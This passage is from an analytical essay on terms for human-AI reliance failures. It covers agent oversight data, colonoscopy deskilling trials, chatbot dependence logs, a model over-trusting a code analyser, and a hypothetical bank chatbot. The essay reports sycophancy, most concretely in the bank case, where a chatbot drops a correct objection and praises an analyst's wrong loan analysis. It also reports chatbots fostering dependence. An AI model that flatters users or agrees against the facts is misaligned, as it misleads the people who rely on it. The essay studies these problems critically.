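Anthropic interprets experienced users' fewer manual approvals and more frequent interruptions as a change in how people supervise the agent. On this reading, new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, so a fall in manual approvals alone does not establish complacency. But experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The extra interruptions could also come mainly from sessions without automatic approval. The interruption rate in automatically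 approved sessions alone would be better evidence of whether people were still watching.

Counting every interruption as oversight would overstate how often people catch mistakes, because people also interrupt for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The experienced users are also unusual. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

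Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A Claude model classified the actions and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. But people may have reviewed some of the work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot observe.

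How much people delegate is a poor guide to whether they delegate too much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Users with more expertise delegated more per instruction and tended to get better results. An expert's instruction typically led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about five for a novice's. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

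That comparison has a weakness, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who gives precise instructions and asks for specific checks may look like an expert and also leave clearer evidence of success. Anthropic did not observe whether anyone used the code afterwards, or whether it contained mistakes the tests missed.

Anthropic argues from its data on autonomy that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though approval fatigue supports it. The data does not show that the alternative, monitoring an agent and stopping it when necessary, catches more harmful actions. Establishing this would require a test with known errors.

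### Dependence and lost skill

Over-reliance concerns a particular decision, while dependence is a lasting pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgement, skill or relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues note that either can occur without the other. A tourist who follows a chatbot's wrong directions once has over-relied on it but does not depend on it. An accountant who has used a calculator for every sum for 20 years depends on it, but does not over-rely on it if it is practically always right. Ibrahim and colleagues worry more about chatbots than calculators because chatbots are less reliable and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement. Losing those abilities would also make a chatbot's mistakes harder to notice.

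To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to test them without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did this for colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the large bowel. An important measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The researchers used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

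*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before the change (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after it (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

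The design leaves room for other explanations, and the review mentions trends over time, differences between patients and seasonal variation. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so it roughly compared autumn with winter. Differences between patients could matter a great deal, since those aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Exposure to AI was still associated with about 31% lower odds of detection after adjustment for factors including age and sex, but adjustment cannot account for differences that the records did not capture.

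Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They might have become used to the AI highlighting suspicious areas and searched less thoroughly on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggested a negative effect on doctors' "behaviour", which could include such a habit. Doctors might drop the habit soon after they stopped using the AI, but they would take longer to recover a lost skill.

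*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
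|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed measurably from their results before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, so the effect on them may have been stronger and may fade once the AI is gone.

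The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish one. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it, and people are unlikely to lose skill that way. Their results are also compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Such a fall, of five points, would be almost as large as the one in Poland. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, because the third phase came on average 17 months after the first. Pedersen and colleagues also count six of the 13 individual doctors as having lost skill, but some of these changes are probably due to chance. One inexperienced doctor did only 17 examinations in the last phase.

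Commentators sometimes merge the terms for these problems. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, says that "over-reliance on AI, referred to as automation bias" might erode a doctor's performance. This treats an act (over-reliance), a tendency (automation bias) and a possible long-term result (worse performance) as one process. The detection rates in Poland and Norway measure only the long-term result. A doctor who never over-relies on AI could still get out of practice by correctly following excellent advice for years.

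### Emotional reliance and usage logs

Companies that run chatbots can look for dependence in their records of conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They used language models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of them without revealing individual users' messages. Two of their scales concern emotional reliance:

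| Level | Reliance and dependency | Attachment |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is one resource among many | The user treats it as a practical tool |
| Mild | Habitual checking, or discomfort without it | Pleasant routines, but independent self-worth |
| Moderate | Distress when it is unavailable, and difficulty functioning | It takes the place of a close relationship |
| Severe | The user cannot get through the day without it | The user's sense of identity depends on it |

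Researchers examined 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, about one in 400 of the total. Nearly all the summaries of these conversations describe intensive use for support, and many also describe compulsive use, dismissal of help from other people, or worry about losing access. Some users asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first. Such details are better evidence of dependence than hours of use, since a programmer may use a chatbot all day without being distressed when it is unavailable.

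Sharma and colleagues treat reliance and attachment as risk factors for "disempowerment", the harm they want to detect. Disempowerment occurs when a conversation leaves a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. The researchers distinguish potential from actual disempowerment. For example, they see potential when a user lets the chatbot write every message to a partner, and they count the disempowerment as actual if the user then sends a message and writes "it wasn't me".

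Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%, and signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018%. The researchers regard the last two figures as likely lower bounds, because people may not recognise the harm or may never return to tell the chatbot about it. Regret is an imperfect sign of harm, though, since someone may regret a message because the reply was unkind, even if the message expressed exactly what they wanted to say.

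The classifications are uncertain too. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Role-play can also make users' words misleading. Some conversations in which users called the chatbot "Master" involved creative role-play, and the method also picked up conversations in which users wanted the chatbot to call them "Master".

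Single conversations are also a poor way to study dependence. A woman who talks to a chatbot every night after her husband's death may write nothing alarming on any one night, and whether she depends on it may only become clear over several months. The analysis could not follow someone like her over time, because privacy rules limited it to single transcripts. It also can't show whether the chatbot replaced her friends or she turned to it because she had none. To find out, researchers would need to ask people about their relationships before they start using a chatbot and again later, as in the three-week experiment on sycophantic chatbots.

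Sharma and colleagues studied trends over time using conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users giving ratings may also have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so training a chatbot on such ratings could make the problem worse, as it can with sycophancy.

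### When a model relies on a tool

Language models also receive advice, including from other software. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that look for security flaws in computer code with help from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They used pairs of functions (short sections of a program), one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Some flawed functions came with a false note from the analyser that a missing safety check was present, and some repaired ones came with a false note that the check was missing. The models could detect either error by reading the code.

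Liu and Gao compared these false notes with true notes about the same operations. The model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flawed functions when given a false assurance, compared with 75% when given true notes. With a false alarm, it correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions, up from 67%, apparently because the alarm made it look for the check, which it then found. Across 11 model configurations, false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, but false assurances did for five in the main comparison.

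The model could recognise most false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During the ordinary task, it disputed a false assurance in only 28% of its answers, compared with 80% for a false alarm. Adding the results of a separate check to the notes raised its detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new examples. A second model improved half as much, which could be chance. Rewording the notes produced a larger gain at first, but the gain shrank and was no longer significant when Liu and Gao repeated the test on other functions.

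The results come from one purpose-built analyser and from C and C++ functions shown to the models without the rest of the program. A real analyser's mistakes might be harder to spot, and a model with access to the whole program might have more evidence that the analyser was wrong.

The concept of reliance applies well to models because reliance is a behaviour. If a false note changes a model's verdict, the model relied on the note. Researchers can measure this more directly than with people by giving the model the same function again, without the note or any memory of its first attempt. They can also measure over-reliance once they choose a standard for how much reliance on the analyser is appropriate.

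The distinction between errors of commission and omission is harder to apply here, because a model that accepts a false assurance follows a wrong statement, as in an error of commission, but misses a flaw, as in an error of omission. The finding also seems to contradict Dixon and colleagues' experiments, in which false alarms did people more harm than misses, but the conditions differed. People learn to ignore an alarm after it has been wrong several times, while these models judged each function with no experience of earlier false alarms.

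Automation bias is a reasonable name for the pattern if it means only a tendency to favour the analyser's output. Complacency is harder to apply, because it requires other work that competes for attention, and Liu and Gao did not vary how much other work the models had. Trust, as Lee and See define it, requires vulnerability, but a model loses nothing when it misses a flaw. Deskilling does not apply to these models, since nothing they did in the experiment changed their training. Programmers who stop reading code because a model checks it could still lose the ability to check it themselves.

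## What would a shared vocabulary need to record?

Several organisations and research teams have tried to describe what goes wrong between people and AI systems in terms that more than one field can use. They differ a great deal in which problems they separate and which they group together.

### What existing categories separate and merge

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI from the US standards agency, defines 12 risks. One is "human-AI configuration", which covers arrangements or interactions that can lead people to treat a system inappropriately as human, avoid it, defer to it, rely on it too much or become emotionally entangled with it.

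NIST separates a system's mistakes from people's responses to them by treating confident false statements as a different risk, "confabulation". But "human-AI configuration" covers an attitude (aversion), a tendency (automation bias), an act (over-reliance) and a relationship that may last for years. None of NIST's 12 risk definitions mentions sycophancy. If a chatbot tells a user that their wrong answer is right, the statement counts as confabulation and the user's acceptance of it may be over-reliance, but neither term records that the chatbot was wrong because it agreed with the user's mistake.

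*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses "bias" in its title for both AI systems and the decisions people make with them. The word could then mean that a lending model scores one group of applicants too low, or that a loan officer follows the model too readily. Better training data might correct the scores, but it would not change how readily the officer follows them.

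Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The category "overreliance and unsafe use", taken from an earlier taxonomy, covers trusting, relying on or anthropomorphising AI systems, emotional dependence, malicious exploitation of a user's trust, and harm from using AI in a medical emergency. A separate category covers handing over key decisions and losing the ability to think for oneself, though both definitions mention autonomy.

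Over-reliance came eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues point out that all the experts chose their top concerns, while only those with relevant knowledge rated the severity of a risk. The severity scale may also have contributed, because its ten areas of harm included injury, financial loss and privacy, but none was specifically for emotional harm or lost skills. The experts may also have had different cases in mind, such as a lonely teenager or a wrong dose in an emergency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may have hidden important distinctions.

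Eckhardt and colleagues keep more things apart, starting with trust and reliance. They divide the four components of their framework into nine items for classifying experiments:

| Component | Items |
|---|---|
| Environment | The task, the use case, and the setting, such as an online study or one with medical experts |
| Interaction | Whether people answer before they see advice, and how researchers measure reliance |
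| Person | Training with the system, and feedback on performance |
| AI system | Whether it is real or simulated, and whether it comes with explanations or information about its accuracy |

These items describe an experiment well, but they leave out workload, the time and effort of checking, and anyone's authority to step in, which a description of a workplace would need. Eckhardt and colleagues do discuss time pressure elsewhere. The items also omit whether the AI's advice changes with the user's opinion. Some of the gaps lie in the experiments themselves. Eckhardt and colleagues classified 38 of their 71 articles as giving participants neither training with the AI nor feedback, but suspect that some researchers provided these without reporting them. In a few experiments the AI was always right, so participants could not over-rely on it by accepting a wrong answer.

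### Two terms with three relationships

People who use both "over-reliance" and "automation bias" disagree on how the two are related. NIST calls over-reliance an example of automation bias. Ibrahim and colleagues report that some researchers use automation bias to explain over-reliance, which makes it a cause. The EU AI Act describes automation bias as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output, so the two terms are nearly synonymous there. A reader who finds "automation bias" in an incident report therefore can't tell whether the investigator saw someone accept a wrong answer or is proposing a reason for it.

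According to Ibrahim and colleagues, definitions of over-reliance from different disciplines agree that it is usually unintentional, comes from misplaced trust or expectations, and produces measurable failures of judgement or oversight. But the first two points are explanations, and they do not fit the hurried radiologist who knowingly signs readings she doubts. Including a cause in the definition also makes it harder to study what causes over-reliance.

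*Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a review of about 60 papers from several fields, defines over-reliance more simply, as occurring when users start accepting incorrect AI outputs. This definition is easy to apply and does not specify a cause, but it also counts people who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### What a description has to state

One way to decide what a shared description needs is to look for pairs of incidents that would be identical on paper without a particular fact, but that call for different remedies. That test gives seven items:

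1. Who moved towards whom. The same match can come from a doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis or a chatbot that adopts the doctor's.
2. What each would have answered alone. Otherwise, nobody can separate influence from coincidence.
3. Whether the output was right, or by what standard someone judged it. One bank may call a loan a mistake because the borrower defaulted, and another because the analyst broke a lending rule.
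4. What the person could have checked, and at what cost. Overlooking a gauge on the same screen is different from not ordering a test that takes a week.
5. The unit and the time span. A researcher might count sentences, decisions or months of use.
6. Who could have intervened. A user who can't change a chatbot's settings depends on somebody else to do it.
7. Whether each cause is observed or inferred. An investigator may have tested the effect of a deadline, or only noticed that there was one.

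What a person would have answered alone is the hardest thing to establish. Experiments that show participants the advice immediately tend to overestimate reliance, while those that collect an unaided answer first can underestimate it. Eckhardt and colleagues point out that nobody can yet measure either error, so a description should include the experimental design that produced its figures.

A shared vocabulary would also need to record how a study decided which answers were right or wrong. In the lending experiments that Eckhardt and colleagues reviewed, researchers compared participants' decisions with whether the borrower later repaid, although events outside the data often cause a default. Researchers have also labelled tasks as subjective even though their answers could be checked, such as estimating what share of the public would find a painting creative. Whether the painting is creative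 is a matter of taste, but a survey could measure how many people think it is.

Leaving out the time span can hide opposite trends. Suppose one analyst follows a system's advice in 3 of her first 10 decisions and 9 of her next 10, while a colleague goes from 9 to 3. Over all 20 decisions, both followed it 60% of the time. Eckhardt and colleagues use a similar hypothetical example to warn that a short experiment could give the same average for someone who will soon follow every recommendation and someone who will soon stop using the system.

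To describe intervention, it helps to separate the three parts of responsibility that Saeri and colleagues define: obligation (who should lead efforts to address a risk), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). Their experts gave a single rating for all three, so someone with a duty to act but no means might get the same score as someone with the means but no duty. An incident description can record who was able to act and what they did. Whether they ought to have acted depends on laws, contracts and moral judgement, and Saeri and colleagues note that more data would not settle most disagreements about responsibility.

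### A bank analyst asks for confirmation

Suppose a furniture company asks a bank for a £2 million loan. The bank's rules require the company's yearly earnings to be at least 1.25 times its yearly repayments. An analyst finds earnings of £500,000 and repayments of £350,000, a ratio of 1.43, and drafts a memo recommending the loan. But £150,000 of the earnings came from selling a warehouse, which the company can't do again next year. Without the sale, the ratio is 1.0, so the loan breaks the rule.

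The analyst uploads the accounts to the bank's chatbot, writes that the company can comfortably afford the loan, and asks whether it agrees. The chatbot agrees and praises her analysis. She attaches its reply to her memo as a second opinion, and her manager approves the loan.

When an auditor discovers the mistake, the bank gives the chatbot the same accounts and the same question in 40 new conversations. It includes the analyst's opinion in half of them. The chatbot mentions the warehouse in 16 of the 20 conversations without her opinion and in only 5 of the 20 with it. The bank can now fill in most of a record:

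| What to record | The bank's entry | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved towards whom | The chatbot probably moved towards the analyst; her recommendation stayed the same | Inferred from the 40 conversations; observed in her draft |
| What each would have answered alone | The chatbot would probably have mentioned the sale; the analyst might have found it later | Estimated from 20 conversations; unknown |
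| The standard | The recommendation broke the bank's lending rule; the company may still repay | Observed; not yet known |
| What she could have checked | A note in the accounts, in about 10 minutes; she had 24 minutes for each application | Observed |
| Unit and time span | One recommendation and one conversation | Observed |
| Who could have intervened | The analyst, her manager, the team that set up the chatbot and the company that developed it | Observed in the bank's procedures and contracts |
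| Causes | Her opinion made the chatbot less likely to mention the sale; nobody knows why she did not read the note | Tested; unknown |

The 40 conversations are good evidence about the chatbot in general but weaker evidence about the one conversation that mattered. The chatbot missed the sale in 15 of the 20 conversations that included her opinion and in 4 of the 20 that didn't. If her opinion never helped the chatbot notice the sale, it caused about 11 of every 15 such misses, and the other 4 would have happened anyway.

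The bank cannot repeat the experiment with the analyst, because she now knows about the warehouse. It could give the accounts to other analysts and have a chatbot agree with some analysts and object to others, but their average behaviour might differ from hers. A description should therefore allow "unknown" as an entry.

The record would also look different if she had given the chatbot only her own summary, with a single figure for earnings. The chatbot could not have found the sale, and it would have been reasonable for it to agree given what it had. The cause would lie partly in what she chose to upload.

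### What each field's term leaves out

"Sycophancy" describes the chatbot's part well. The bank tested for it the way AI researchers recommend, by changing only the user's opinion. But the test would have given the same result if the analyst had ignored the reply or her manager had refused the loan. The term also doesn't cover her original mistake, which she made before she opened the chatbot. A less sycophantic model would have been more likely to catch that mistake, but the chatbot missed the sale in a fifth of the conversations even without her opinion.

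The term "automation bias" draws attention to the analyst, who accepted a reply that contradicted the accounts she had in front of her. It is less clear that she favoured the chatbot's output over her own judgement, because the two agreed. She was relying on the chatbot if an objection from it would have led her to withdraw her recommendation. If she would have dismissed the objection, she wanted support for a decision she had already made, and training on the dangers of trusting computers would not help her much. Passi and Vorvoreanu's definition counts both cases as over-reliance, because she accepted an incorrect output.

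"Failure of effective challenge" describes the bank's part only if the term is stretched. In banking supervision it refers to expert review of models, and the current US guidance excludes generative AI. Used more loosely, it means that someone independent should have questioned the memo before the bank lent the money. The manager had the authority to do so, but he saw two matching opinions and no sign that one had shaped the other. The term does not cover how the opinions came to match. If the bank responded by requiring another signature, the next signer would see the same two opinions.

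With the full record, the bank can consider a remedy that none of the three terms suggests by itself. It could have the chatbot assess the accounts before receiving the analyst's opinion, and send that assessment to the manager too. Based on the test, the assessment would mention the warehouse about 80% of the time, though the manager would still have to read it.

### Should every field use the same words?

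A shared vocabulary would help people find relevant research and count incidents correctly. An engineer who searches for "sycophancy" will probably miss decades of cockpit experiments, and a bank supervisor who searches for "effective challenge" may miss both those experiments and the work on sycophancy. If three databases filed the analyst's mistake under three different headings, anyone who added up their totals would count it three times. In its 2024 framework, NIST announced a glossary of terms for managing the risks of generative AI, to add to its existing glossary on trustworthy AI.

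Researchers who study AI advice already share the term "over-reliance" but define it differently, so their formulas gave 18%, 50% and 70% for the same radiologist. Agreeing on what to record would have helped them more than another definition.

The fields also have good reason to keep their own terms, since they use them for different purposes. A developer needs a training target, such as a sycophancy score that a computer can calculate for millions of conversations without knowing what the users did next. An interface designer needs to know what people look at, skip and accept. A regulator needs a legal duty that falls on an identifiable organisation and that a court can apply.

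Merging the terms could weaken the legal ones. Under the GDPR's current phrase, "based solely on automated processing", a loan applicant's right to contest a decision does not depend on how accurate the credit score is. If lawmakers changed the phrase to "based on over-reliance", a bank whose staff copied a very accurate score could argue that they had relied on it appropriately, and an applicant it refused might lose that right.

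A single heading can also make it unclear who is responsible. NIST offers one possible grouping of its 12 risks, with human-AI configuration under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)", alongside help with making weapons, though it notes that some risks belong in more than one group. A chatbot's developer could cite that grouping to present the analyst's case as a user's error, even though the chatbot had changed its answer to suit her.

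Spreading the blame evenly is no better. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many parties share responsibility that none accepts it. If the bank filed the incident as a "human-AI failure", the developer could wait for the bank to retrain its staff while the bank waited for a better model. With the separate terms, it is at least clear that the developer has to reduce sycophancy and the bank has to arrange a proper review.

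### A translation table

Fields can keep their own terms and still use each other's evidence if someone translates between them. Five fields would need ten translations to cover every pair, but only five if each field translated its terms into the same plain description. The table below describes seven terms this way and lists their nearest equivalents.

| Term | In plain words | Nearest terms elsewhere | Where the match fails |
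|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (AI research) | The system moved towards the user's view further than the facts or situation warranted | A reviewer's lack of independence (banking) | A reviewer may have something to gain; a model needs no motive |
| Error of commission (human factors) | The person followed a wrong output without checking it, or despite contrary evidence | Over-reliance (research on AI advice) | Some measures of over-reliance include people who already had the wrong answer |
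| Complacency (human factors) | The person, busy with other work, checked less often than a stated standard requires | Inadequate monitoring (accident reports); approval fatigue (coding agents) | A missed fault or a high approval rate does not show how often the person should have checked |
| Disuse (human factors) | The person neglected a system that could have helped | Under-reliance; algorithm aversion | People can prefer human advice and still give a poor algorithm too much weight |
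| Solely automated decision (data protection) | No person had a real influence on the result | Complete reliance | Complete reliance may be the best strategy, but the legal protections still apply |
| Effective challenge (banking) | Independent experts examined the model and could get it changed | Human oversight (EU AI Act) | An overseer can correct individual outputs without examining the model |
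| Dependence (AI research) | Over time, the person has come to use AI in place of their own judgement, skill or relationships | Emotional entanglement (NIST); de-skilling (aviation) | Entanglement concerns feelings and de-skilling concerns ability; a person can have one without the other |

The last column matters most in practice. Suppose a developer tells the bank that its new chatbot abandons correct answers in 10% of tests, down from 30%. A compliance officer could look up "sycophancy" and see that the figure measures how the chatbot responds to users, not how many analysts accept wrong answers. To estimate that, she would still need a test with the bank's own staff and accounts.

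Few organisations would have time to complete the full record for every decision. The analyst handles 20 applications a day, and five minutes of paperwork on each would take 100 minutes a day. The bank could complete the record for known mistakes and for a random sample of other decisions. It needs the sample because the chatbot may have agreed just as readily with analysts who happened to be right, and nobody would otherwise investigate those conversations.
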